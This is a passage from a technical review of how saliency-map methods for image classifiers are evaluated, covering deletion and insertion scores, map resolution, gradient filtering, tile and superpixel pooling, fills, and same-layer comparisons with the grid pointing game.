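where $\hat s$ is the regression's map. For each patch, $d$ is the average class probability when the patch is visible minus the average when it is hidden. This tie-break does use evidence from the model. However, they enlarge both maps to the image's size and blur $d$ with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is half a patch, so the order of pixels inside a patch again depends on its neighbours.

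### What the shared grid leaves unchanged

An enlarged coarse map still removes pixels in solid, growing blobs, while a full-resolution map may remove scattered pixels. Scoring every map pixel by pixel probably wouldn't eliminate the advantage of coarse maps on insertion, even if that advantage came only from larger removal units. By the argument about nested grids, a pixel ranking that keeps each cell together scores almost the same as the cell ranking.

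*Learn to Rank* reports results that fit this. On ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network, its pixel-level method AHA had a deletion score of 0.174, against 0.275 for enlarged Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM scored higher on insertion, with 0.627 to AHA's 0.591. These scores are averages over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. With three optional optimisation steps on each test image, AHA's insertion score rose to 0.608, still below Grad-CAM's.

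The pattern was weaker on a vision transformer. TIS, which removes sets of patches from the transformer's input, beat AHA on insertion by 0.638 to 0.611 and lost narrowly on deletion, where lower is better, by 0.142 to 0.138. With the three extra steps, AHA won on both scores. It also clearly beat Grad-CAM on both, so resolution doesn't determine the result of every comparison. AHA also has the advantage of being trained on versions of the scores.

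Englebert and colleagues had seen the same split in 2022, when they enlarged CAMs bilinearly and scored them alongside gradient maps. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients did well on deletion and very poorly on insertion. They concluded that the scores have limits for comparing dissimilar kinds of method.

A clearer case comes from maps that one method computes at different layers of one network. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) computed such maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. They enlarged the hidden-layer maps to the input size and scored them with deletion and insertion. On ordinary ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 classifiers, all three methods got their best deletion score at a layer with 56×56 cells and their best insertion score at a coarser layer,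 with 28×28, 14×14 or 7×7 cells. On ResNet-50, for example, DeepLift's best deletion score was 0.044 at 56×56, and its best insertion score was 0.706 at 14×14.

Moving to another layer also changes the depth being explained, and some of the best scores came from slightly modified versions of the networks. Even so, fine maps still scored better on deletion and coarser maps on insertion after enlargement. The exception was the adversarially trained ResNet-50, where Integrated Gradients got its best deletion and insertion scores at the input layer. Gradients of such networks are less noisy, which may explain why the finest grid did not worsen its insertion score.

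The size chosen for the shared grid can matter too. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, compared two methods of reconstructing small photographs from a network's internal signals. The photographs had 32×32 pixels and were enlarged to 224×224 for the network. On a measure of structural similarity, where higher is better, the first method scored 0.603 and the second 0.329 at the enlarged size. When Shu compared the same outputs at 32×32, the first scored 0.275 and the second 0.444. Reconstructed pictures are not saliency maps, but the reversal shows how much a comparison can depend on the size chosen.

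### Adding real detail inside a cell

The order of pixels inside a coarse cell can also come from the network. Englebert and colleagues start with the CAM of the last layer and refine it with feature maps from earlier, finer layers. At each stage they enlarge the current map, divide a finer map by its average within each coarse cell, and multiply the two.

Suppose a coarse cell has the value 8 and covers four finer cells with the values 3, 1, 0 and 0. Ignoring interpolation between neighbouring cells, the finer values are divided by their average, which is 1, and multiplied by 8. The refined map therefore has the values 24, 8, 0 and 0, whose average is still 8. The area keeps its average importance from the last layer, distributed according to the values from the earlier layer.

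One version of the method, PCAM⁺, weights feature maps in the same way as Score-CAM, an existing CAM method that works only at the last layer, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the added detail. On ResNet-50, the refinement improved insertion from 0.65 to 0.67 and deletion from 0.31 to 0.29. On VGG16, deletion improved from 0.19 to 0.17, but insertion worsened from 0.59 to 0.58. The gains are small given that the map went from 7×7 or 14×14 cells to nearly or exactly the resolution of the image. Englebert and colleagues also made CAMs from early layers alone, and these highlighted things all over the image, largely regardless of the class.

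### Filtering the gradient

Full-resolution methods, by contrast, produce maps with a lot of fine detail, much of which may be noise from the network's pooling and strides. Muzellec and colleagues proposed FORGrad to remove this noise. It uses a Fourier transform to rewrite the gradient as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the image to fine ones that change at every pixel. It then discards the patterns above a cut-off frequency, turns the rest back into a gradient, and passes that to the saliency method.

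They choose a separate cut-off $\sigma$ for each combination of network and method:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma \; \text{average of } \big(\text{insertion} - \text{deletion}\big) \text{ over 1,280 images}.$$

The candidate cut-offs range from 224, which leaves the gradient unchanged, to almost zero. In one example with Input×Gradient, the best cut-off was 10, so the finest pattern left in the gradient repeats every few tens of pixels. At 5, the map became too diffuse to read.

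They then scored the methods on another 1,280 images. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score on ResNet-50 (higher is better). The middle column is a control in which they filtered the finished map instead of the gradient.

| Method | No filter | Filter on the finished map | Filter on the gradient (FORGrad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ("Saliency") | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
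| Input×Gradient | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Grad-CAM scored 0.31 and RISE 0.41 on the same images. The filter moved SmoothGrad from well behind Grad-CAM to well ahead of it and close to RISE. Filtered SmoothGrad took 48 seconds to produce 100 maps, while RISE took 626. The filter did not improve the scores of VarGrad and SquareGrad, which use the variance and the squares of gradients from noisy copies of the image.

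The filter worked less well on other networks. On a vision transformer, it raised the plain gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10. On a ConvNeXt network, it lowered the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.07, so a cut-off chosen on one set of images doesn't always help on another.

### Less noise or a metric that prefers smooth maps?

Muzellec and colleagues think the gains come from removing noise. Insertion minus deletion may instead give smooth maps higher scores whether or not they describe the model better.

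The gradient predicts the effect of a small change $\varepsilon$ in the image through the Taylor approximation $f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)$. Their main evidence for the noise interpretation is that removing the high frequencies barely harmed these predictions. After ResNet-50, they repeated the test on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. On these two models, replacing the gradient with zeros or shuffling its values gave errors about ten times as large as those of the most heavily filtered gradient, and replacing it with smooth blobs in random places at least doubled the error. So the filtered gradient's broad patterns were in the right places, and smoothness alone does not explain its success.

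This is good evidence about small changes, but deletion replaces pixels outright, often one pixel without its neighbours. A toy example from Herdt and colleagues helps show why this matters. A 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across an image two pixels at a time, and the output is the sum of its responses. The gradient therefore repeats 1, 1, 1 and −1 in every 2×2 block. Smoothing would replace all four values with their average, 0.5.

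If all four pixels in a block become brighter by 1, the output rises by 2, and the smoothed gradient predicts this exactly. If only the fourth pixel becomes brighter by 1, the output falls by 1, but the smoothed gradient predicts a rise of 0.5. The unsmoothed gradient of −1 is correct for that pixel. Whether it counts as noise depends on whether the map is supposed to describe single pixels or larger areas.

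The control in the middle column of the table supports the noise interpretation more directly. If maps scored better simply because they were smooth, filtering the finished map should work at least as well as filtering the gradient. It worked less well for Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, even though both methods multiply the filtered gradient by values from the image, which puts fine detail back into the map. Integrated Gradients scored 0.31 when FORGrad filtered the gradient, but only 0.26 when the finished map was filtered instead.

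Muzellec and colleagues also tested the metric with random maps that contain no information about the model. They made 1,000 smooth maps, each with one soft blob in a random place, and 1,000 scattered maps with the same values spread over random pixels.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
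| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random, smooth | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

They conclude that insertion minus deletion has no apparent bias, although scattered random maps scored 0.059 higher than smooth ones, more than half of what the plain gradient gained from FORGrad. The whole lead came from deletion, where removing scattered random pixels was almost as destructive as removing those chosen by the gradient. On insertion, the scattered maps did slightly worse than the smooth ones. The metric evidently doesn't automatically reward smoothness, but a random blob usually misses the object, so the experiment can't rule out a bonus for smoothness in maps that are already roughly right. During insertion, a blob over a dog's face restores a recognisable piece of the dog, and scattered pixels from the same area may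 not.

The separate insertion and deletion scores suggest that something like this happens. Another control in the FORGrad paper filled removed pixels with random noise. FORGrad raised the insertion scores of six of the seven gradient methods and left the seventh unchanged, while the deletion scores of five got slightly worse. For the plain gradient, insertion went from 0.27 to 0.37 and deletion from 0.08 to 0.09. The paper's statistical analysis found strong evidence that the filter changed insertion scores, with a Bayes factor of 11.33 in favour of a difference, but only weak evidence for deletion, with a factor of 1.79. A coarser grid also improved I-GOS's insertion score and worsened its deletion score.

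Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off to maximise insertion minus deletion, then reported results on the same metric. They tuned it on separate images, which prevents it from fitting quirks of the test images but not from fitting the metric. Grad-CAM had no setting tuned in this way, so SmoothGrad's lead of 0.06 over it combines the effects of cleaner gradients and tuning.

### A measure with the opposite bias

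μFidelity is a different test of the same maps. It replaces random sets of pixels with a baseline and checks whether the sets with more saliency cause larger drops in the class score:

$$\mu\text{F} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i\in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S\to\text{baseline}})\right).$$

Here $S$ is a random set of pixels, $a_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$, and the correlation is computed over many such sets. The measure does not depend on ranking pixels from most to least important, so it is a useful check on insertion and deletion.

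FORGrad barely changed the μFidelity scores. The plain gradient went from 0.40 to 0.39 and SmoothGrad from 0.45 to 0.44. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the metric's strong bias towards high frequencies, and their results for random maps support that explanation. Scattered noise scored 0.310, more than twice the 0.140 of the smooth random maps and not far below the plain gradient's 0.390. RISE had the best insertion minus deletion score of all, but its μFidelity was only 0.34, slightly above that of scattered noise.

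That bias makes μFidelity a poor test here, because it could hide a real improvement. It also means that μFidelity does not independently confirm FORGrad's benefit. For each model and method, some cut-off improved μFidelity too, but it was not always the one that maximised insertion minus deletion. If the filter only separated noise from signal, one would expect the best cut-offs for the two measures to be closer together.

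I think the evidence supports a limited version of the noise interpretation.

The broad patterns in a gradient carry most of its information about larger areas of the image, and filtering the gradient helps more than blurring the map. The size of the gain in the table is less reliable, because it comes mainly from insertion and from a cut-off tuned on the score itself.

### Smoother maps that scored worse

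Herdt and colleagues smoothed their hidden-layer maps without tuning anything on deletion or insertion. They targeted the checkerboard pattern that strided convolutions leave in the gradient, and tried three remedies:

- **Replacement layers:** they replaced each strided convolution after the first with two ordinary convolutions and a bilinear shrinking step between them, and trained these to imitate the original layer.
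- **Averaged gradient:** they left the network's predictions alone, but shifted the gradient at each of these layers by zero or one cell in each direction and averaged the four versions.
- **Averaged forward pass:** they ran each of these layers on four shifted copies of its input and averaged the outputs, which changes the network's predictions as well as its gradients.

The table shows the results for DeepLift. The reductions in total variation are averages over four networks, and the changes in score are averages over the hidden layers of the ImageNet networks.

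| Remedy | Reduction in total variation | Change in insertion score | Change in deletion score | ResNet-34 accuracy (originally 73.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement layers | 10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% (worse) | 73.1% |
| Averaged gradient | 13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% (worse) | 73.3% |
| Averaged forward pass | 17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% (worse) | 53.3% |

The smoothest maps had the worst scores, but they also came from a classifier that the averaged forward pass had made less accurate. ResNet-34 lost 20 percentage points of accuracy this way, so its poor scores can't be attributed to smoothness alone.

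The averaged gradient is the cleanest test because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Insertion scores hardly changed and deletion scores got worse. If the percentages are relative, the loss is small in absolute terms, since a 16.2% rise on a deletion score of 0.05 is less than 0.01, but its direction is still informative. For the replacement layers, Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolutions make the original network rely more on some pixels than on others, while the modified network uses them more evenly. With the averaged gradient, the network still relies on pixels unevenly but the map no longer shows this, which would explain why removing the top-ranked pixels lowers the classifier's confidence less.

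Their averaging also reaches only one cell in each direction at each layer, whereas FORGrad can remove all detail finer than a few tens of pixels, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. Mild smoothing that was not tuned on the scores improved insertion scores little or not at all and worsened deletion scores. The large improvements appeared when the amount of smoothing was chosen to maximise the score.

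## Ranking regions of one fixed size

Even after a map is enlarged or smoothed, the test can still remove scattered pixels for one method and solid blobs for another. A more direct remedy is to divide the image into equal regions and remove each region whole. The test combines each map's values within a region into one number (pooling), then removes the regions in order of that number. At each step, it has removed the same number of equal regions for every method. Those regions can still be scattered across the image, but a method can no longer gain from the removal of isolated pixels.

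Vision transformers divide the image into patches, so recent work on them often uses those patches as the regions. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes the 196 patches one by one and subtracts the MoRF area from the LeRF area. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) masks patches because both methods it compares work on a 14×14 grid. In *READ* (2026), which deals with video, the test ranks whole frames, patches within each frame, and patches across the entire clip. Convolutional networks don't divide the image this way, so researchers choose square tiles or superpixels.

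### Pooling the values in a tile

The pooling rule can decide the ranking. Take three tiles of four pixels each:

| Tile | Pixel values | Sum | Mean of absolute values | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6, −6, 6, −6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10, 0, 0, −1 | 9 | 2.75 | 10 |

The sum ranks the tiles A, C, B. The mean of absolute values ranks them B, A, C, and the maximum ranks them C, B, A. Each tile comes first under one rule and last under another.

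The right choice depends on what the values mean. If each value is a pixel's contribution to the class score, and the contributions add up, removing a tile lowers the score by the tile's sum, so removing B would change nothing. Integrated Gradients comes fairly close to this, because its values add up to the difference between the class scores of the image and the baseline. The sum of the plain gradient over a tile predicts how the score changes when every pixel in the tile becomes slightly brighter, not when the tile is removed. Taking absolute values prevents cancelling, but it counts evidence against the class as evidence for it. The maximum depends on a single pixel, so one noisy value can move a whole tile up the ranking.

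*A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) says the older test ranks 9×9-pixel regions by their central pixels, which ignores the other 80 values in each region. IROF, a metric discussed in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, 2026), ranks regions by their mean value. For square tiles of equal size, the mean and the sum give the same order. For superpixels, which vary in size, the sum favours large regions. For example, it ranks a region of 2,000 pixels worth 1 each above one of 500 pixels worth 3 each, although the smaller region has the higher mean.

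Each pixel has three values, one per colour channel, so pooling starts within the pixel. Kakati and Puhan take the absolute value of their sum, so a pixel with the values 1, −5 and 2 scores 2 and one with 3, 3 and 3 scores 9. *FRInGe* keeps the largest absolute value instead, which gives scores of 5 and 3 and reverses the order.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, averaged maps within 25 superpixels per image and scored them by LeRF minus MoRF on ResNet-50. Using absolute values instead of signed values raised the score for Input×Gradient from 0.05 to 0.19, but the score for Integrated Gradients only from 0.23 to 0.24. Input×Gradient can therefore look barely better than a random ranking if the signs are kept, or nearly as good as Integrated Gradients if they are dropped.

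### The tile degradation test

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, ran a tile test on the full ImageNet validation set. They used tiles of 8×8 pixels and, separately, of 14×14 pixels, which divide a 224×224 image into 784 and 256 pieces. They ranked the tiles by the sum of their values, replaced them one at a time with a constant colour, and did this in both MoRF and LeRF order. To make networks more comparable, they rescaled the class probability $p$ at each step:

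$$s = \frac{p - b}{t - b},$$

where $t$ is the network's average top probability on untouched images and $b$ is its average output on completely degraded ones. The final score is the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. Higher is better, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

Their own method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), adds noise to the feature maps of an intermediate layer. It searches for the most noise it can add while the network still predicts the class. Cells that noise can replace get values near zero. The table gives the results for IBA with its main setting and for nine other methods.

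| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 | ResNet-50, 14×14 | VGG16, 8×8 | VGG16, 14×14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.502 | 0.438 | 0.455 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.287 | 0.305 | 0.326 | 0.362 |
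| Occlusion, 14×14 squares | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| Occlusion, 8×8 squares | 0.162 | 0.130 | 0.267 | 0.258 |
| Gradient, signed | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Changing the tile size swaps only one pair of these ten methods. On ResNet-50, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, overtakes IBA when the tiles are larger. The order of the ten on VGG16 stays the same, but some methods left out of the table move up. With larger tiles, Guided Backpropagation overtakes two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. A variant of IBA that uses a second, trained network overtakes Grad-CAM, again with larger tiles.

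The scores change more for full-resolution methods. Going from 8×8 to 14×14 tiles, Integrated Gradients gains 0.023 on ResNet-50 and 0.033 on VGG16, while Grad-CAM gains 0.005 and 0.007. A larger tile averages over more pixels, which probably cancels more of the noise. Grad-CAM's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.135 to 0.117 on ResNet-50 and from 0.090 to 0.064 on VGG16. Because a lead remains, larger removal units can't be the whole reason for Grad-CAM's good scores. Its map is still much smoother, though. Sixteen 8×8 tiles fit into one of its cells on ResNet-50, so neighbouring tiles tend to be removed together, while the tiles removed with Integrated Gradients may come from all over the image.

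The signed gradient did no better than chance, although its absolute values contain useful information. This is probably because positive and negative values cancel within tiles, and because a gradient's sign indicates whether brightening a pixel would raise the class score, which has little to do with whether the pixel's current content raises it.

Occlusion's poor result, 0.162 on ResNet-50, is more surprising, because occlusion with 8×8 squares measures exactly how much the class score falls when one of the ranked tiles is removed. If the evidence is redundant, removing any single tile barely changes the class score, and the small differences between tiles are almost no help in predicting what happens once many are removed.

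*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) found something similar in tests of more than 300 variants of methods that hide parts of the image. Hiding one region at a time gave an average LeRF minus MoRF score of 13.3%. Hiding thousands of random combinations gave between 24.0% and 25.8%, depending on which of four formulas turned the network's outputs into saliency. The choice of formula mattered little, but the shape of the regions and whether values blended smoothly across their borders had a significant effect. Any difference in score between RISE and LIME in their original forms may therefore come mostly from their regions.

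IBA's top scores may partly reflect how it was tuned. Schulz and colleagues chose its settings by searching for the best degradation score, but used the other methods with the settings their inventors had suggested.

### Squares, superpixels and random groups

Square tiles often straddle the edge of an object and mix it with the background, which superpixels mostly avoid. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) averaged gradient maps within superpixels, squares and random sets of pixels, using the same number of groups for each. They scored the resulting maps on 200 ImageNet images. Each entry below gives deletion (lower is better), then insertion (higher is better), in per cent. Sparsified SmoothGrad is a version of SmoothGrad that discards small values.

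| Method | Single pixels | Superpixels | Squares | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 14.0 / 54.2 | 13.8 / 62.9 | 21.4 / 58.0 | 23.0 / 42.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.3 / 60.5 | 13.4 / 64.4 | 18.5 / 61.8 | 21.2 / 49.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1 / 60.3 | 11.1 / 63.7 | 20.9 / 60.9 | 20.4 / 44.8 |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 14.9 / 61.9 | 13.7 / 61.6 | 19.3 / 60.7 | 25.1 / 45.9 |

Squares made deletion scores clearly worse for all four methods and insertion scores slightly better for three. A coarser grid shifted both scores in the same directions in I-GOS. Superpixels improved insertion for the same three methods, and of those, only Integrated Gradients got a worse deletion score. When deletion is subtracted from insertion, superpixels rank first and squares rank below single pixels for every method.

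As a control, the random groups average over as many pixels as the other groups do, but the pixels are unrelated. Their scores were much worse, so averaging alone doesn't explain the success of superpixels. μFidelity favours scattered maps, and its scores mostly differed less between groupings. For example, the plain gradient's μFidelity was 27.9% with single pixels, 27.2% with superpixels, 26.8% with squares and 24.1% with random groups.

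The grouping also changed which method scored best. SmoothGrad had the best deletion score with single pixels but came third with squares. Sparsified SmoothGrad had the best insertion score with single pixels and the worst with superpixels. Many of the gaps between methods are only a point or two on 200 images, so a larger sample could reverse some of them.

Gong and colleagues wanted maps that stay similar when someone trains the same kind of network again. Small superpixels made the maps much more similar with little loss of μFidelity, but very large ones reduced both similarity and μFidelity. They recommend 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels per image. In a 224×224 image, these average 25 to 50 pixels each, which is smaller than an 8×8 tile.

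Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, found a far larger effect on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with 1,000 test images from a set of small photographs. Averaging the maps within superpixels lowered the LeRF area of Integrated Gradients from 47.7% to 42.1% and raised that of LRP from 25.1% to 69.3%. Which of the two methods ranks higher in a benchmark therefore depends on whether the maps are averaged first.

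Superpixels often follow an object's outline, so removing them can cause the class information leakage that Rong and colleagues described. Boubekki and colleagues searched step by step for the removal order with the largest LeRF area. In a photograph of a bird, the search hid the bird first, and the network still recognised the blank silhouette. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) names the same problem as one reason LIME can fail. In its example photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important superpixel with any of eight simple fills.

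Boubekki and colleagues also object that ordinary superpixels follow colour edges that the network may ignore, so they built alternatives by clustering the network's feature maps. For LRP, these gave a LeRF area of 61.3%, lower than the 69.3% with ordinary superpixels but still far above that of the unpooled map. These regions fit the model better, but they differ between networks, which makes them awkward as a common unit for a benchmark.

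### How region size interacts with the fill

Whether small or large regions are safer to remove depends on what replaces them. Blücher and colleagues removed random superpixels and tracked the probability of the original class. Many small holes lowered this probability more than a few large ones when the fill was the dataset's mean colour or pieces of other photographs. Small holes were less harmful with inpainting, which estimates the missing content from its surroundings, because small gaps are easier to reconstruct, as with ROAD's fill.

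A third kind of fill, commonly used in LIME, paints each superpixel in its own mean colour. This hardly removes small regions, because the smaller the regions, the closer their mean colours come to the original image. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier assigned a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. Painting all the superpixels but one in their mean colours lowered the probability only to 77%, because the result was still a recognisable, simplified picture of the dog. Painting them black lowered it to 9%.

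Blücher and colleagues tested how such choices affect rankings by combining four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000), five fills and two versions of ResNet-50. They used 100 ImageNet images to rank the same full-resolution methods, plus a random order, under all 40 combinations. These gave 17 different rankings with MoRF and 23 with LeRF. Someone could often have made a preferred method win by choosing the right set-up.

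They then checked which choices predicted how closely a ranking agreed with the most common one:

| Choice | Correlation with agreement, MoRF | Correlation with agreement, LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of superpixels | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Fill | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Version of the network | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The fills have no natural order, so the researchers used whichever order gave the highest correlation. Even then, the fill predicted agreement no better than the number of superpixels did. Papers usually discuss their choice of fill, but region size deserves at least as much attention.

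Subtracting MoRF from LeRF reduced the number of rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the order. The degradation test uses the same difference, which may be why tile size changed so few ranks there. But all the methods in the 40 set-ups gave every pixel its own value, so the experiment doesn't show that a comparison between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients would be equally stable. Rankings can also agree because every set-up shares the same bias.

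### Windows on radar images of floods

For images other than everyday photographs, region size has to suit the features the model detects. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that labels each pixel of a 512×512 radar image as water or land. They replaced one window at a time and measured how much the water probability fell in the rest of the area the network had labelled as water. They used windows 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide and repeated the test with superpixels of matching size.

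Larger windows produced larger values, since a 128×128 window covers a sixteenth of the image. Raw values from different window sizes are therefore not comparable. A large square over a narrow river also covers both banks, so its value mixes the effects of water and land. Superpixels that followed the river gave it a different value. Shape had little effect on the range of values, but it affected how they were distributed across the landscape.

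Small windows separate such features better but take longer, because each window requires another run of the network. Without overlap, the image holds 16 of the largest windows and 4,096 of the smallest. Schlegel and Hänsch prefer small windows or superpixels for their detail. But they judged this by eye and ran their deletion test only on 32×32 windows, so it remains unknown which size gives the most faithful maps.

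The fill caused problems here too. Calm water looks dark on radar, so a window filled with the image's lowest value resembles water. The resulting maps ranked land above water, and the deletion curves stayed fairly flat until the test reached the water. Adding random noise didn't work either, because the network labelled noisy regions as water whatever they had contained. For the deletion test, the researchers instead replaced water with the average land value and land with the average water value.

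### Detail inside a tile, and tiles that match a method's grid

A tile test can't check where a map places evidence within a tile. In the worked example, tile C has the values 10, 0, 0 and −1. Moving the 10 to any other corner leaves the sum, mean and maximum unchanged, so a map that marks the wrong pixel gets the same score as one that marks the right pixel. *Learn to Rank* attributes its strong results partly to maps that locate evidence more precisely than whole patches can, but a test that removes whole patches could neither confirm nor refute that.

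Testing single pixels isn't necessarily more informative than testing larger regions. Schulz and colleagues also used Sensitivity-n, a metric similar to μFidelity that hides a fixed number of random pixels at a time. With single pixels, every method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale, and the methods were hard to tell apart. Scores rose to about 30% of the scale with 8×8 tiles.

The same experiment shows how a region size can favour one method. When the test hid only a few tiles, occlusion with 8×8 squares scored perfectly because it had measured its values on the same tiles. Blücher and colleagues' results may show a milder form of this. Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions, scored 0.47 against 0.35 for LRP, and the researchers had computed them on the same 25 superpixels that the test removed. When they computed the values with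 a different fill from the test's, the score fell to 0.40 at worst, but they did not try different regions.

A CAM could benefit in the same way from 32×32 tiles on ResNet-50, which coincide with the cells of its last feature maps. Evidence in a full-resolution map may be split between two tiles, lowering the rank of both, whereas each of the CAM's values already belongs to one tile. The degradation test provides some evidence that this alignment matters little. Its 8×8 tiles fit inside Grad-CAM's cells on both networks and its 14×14 tiles do not, yet Grad-CAM scored slightly higher with the 14×14 tiles. IBA's maps have 28×28 cells on both networks, which the 8×8 tiles match exactly, and its scores differed by no more than 0.003 with the 14×14 tiles. But on ResNet-50 both tile sizes are much smaller than Grad-CAM's cells, so these results don't show what would happen there with 32×32 tiles.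 A simple check would be to repeat such a test with the tiles shifted by half a cell.

If tiles and cells coincide, the test should rank the CAM's original values. Enlarging the map bilinearly and then averaging within tiles doesn't recover them. In a single row of cells, each tile gets three-quarters of its own value plus an eighth of each neighbour's. A cell with the value 4 between a 10 and a 0 then gets 4.25, while a cell with the value 5 between two zeros gets 3.75, so the lower original value ranks higher.

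## Comparing methods at the same network layer

Equal tiles control how much of the image a test removes at each step, but the methods may still explain different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last layers, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) argue in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that this difference makes ordinary comparisons unfair. They propose multi-layer evaluation (ML-Att), which applies every method at the same layer.

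### How equal depth also equalises the grid

ML-Att relies on the split $f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$. A method that normally explains a network in terms of its pixels can just as well explain $f_{\text{explain}}$ in terms of the feature maps that $f_{\text{pre}}$ produces. For Input×Gradient, the value at cell $(i,j)$ of the chosen layer is then

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

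The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps of 7×7 cells. Summing a gradient method's attributions over the feature maps leaves 49 values, as many as Grad-CAM computes there. At a layer with 56×56 cells, both methods produce 56×56 values. Choosing the layer therefore sets both the network depth and the map's resolution, at least for gradient methods and CAMs. Occlusion matches less closely because at inner layers it hides squares of 5×5 cells and moves them two cells at a time.

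HiResCAM also uses the formula above. At the last layer of a ResNet, where the gradient is the same in every cell, Input×Gradient gives the ordinary CAM, up to a constant factor. So does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, because the gradient doesn't change along the integration path. At this layer the two methods can differ from Grad-CAM only in the negative values, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. In VGG19, nonlinear fully connected layers follow the last convolution, so the maps can differ, and it takes an experiment to find out how much.

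### The grid pointing game

Rao and colleagues compared the methods with the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele had introduced in 2021. The test arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2×2 grid and asks for a saliency map for one of the classes. A good map puts its positive values in the quarter that contains that class. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive saliency of pixel $p$ and $x_i$ is the right quarter, the score is

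$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j} A^+(p)}.$$

If the four quarters contain positive saliency of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the first quarter is the correct one, the score is 0.6. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

The researchers used ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 maps per method for each version of the test. Each grid measured 448×448 pixels, so the last-layer maps had 14×14 cells on ResNets and 28×28 on VGG19. They enlarged these maps to the size of the grid using bilinear interpolation.

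The test needs no hand-drawn boxes and removes no pixels, but it measures localisation rather than deletion or insertion. It is also coarse. Each quarter is 224 pixels wide, so a map with only four cells could score almost perfectly, and finding the right detail inside a photograph does not raise a method's score.

The score also assumes that the other three photographs contain no evidence for the class. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, dogs of two breeds sat in opposite corners, and features of one dog affected the score for the other's breed. A map that marked both dogs would have been correct but would have lost points.

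### Regions that cannot have mattered

DiFull, short for "fully disconnected", removes this uncertainty. It passes the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gives each one its own copy of the final classification layers. The class score for the top-left photograph then cannot depend on the other three, so any saliency on them is certainly wrong. Painting the other photographs grey would not guarantee this, because the grey areas could still give the network information.

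Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners, to test whether methods mark every example of a class, even one the network didn't use. Grad-CAM marked both photographs. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 in both corners, and the gradient is 1 throughout the top-left quarter and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.25 and multiplies the whole map by that average, so both corners get 0.25. Input×Gradient multiplies the map by the gradient cell by cell, so the top-left corner gets 1 and the bottom-right gets 0.

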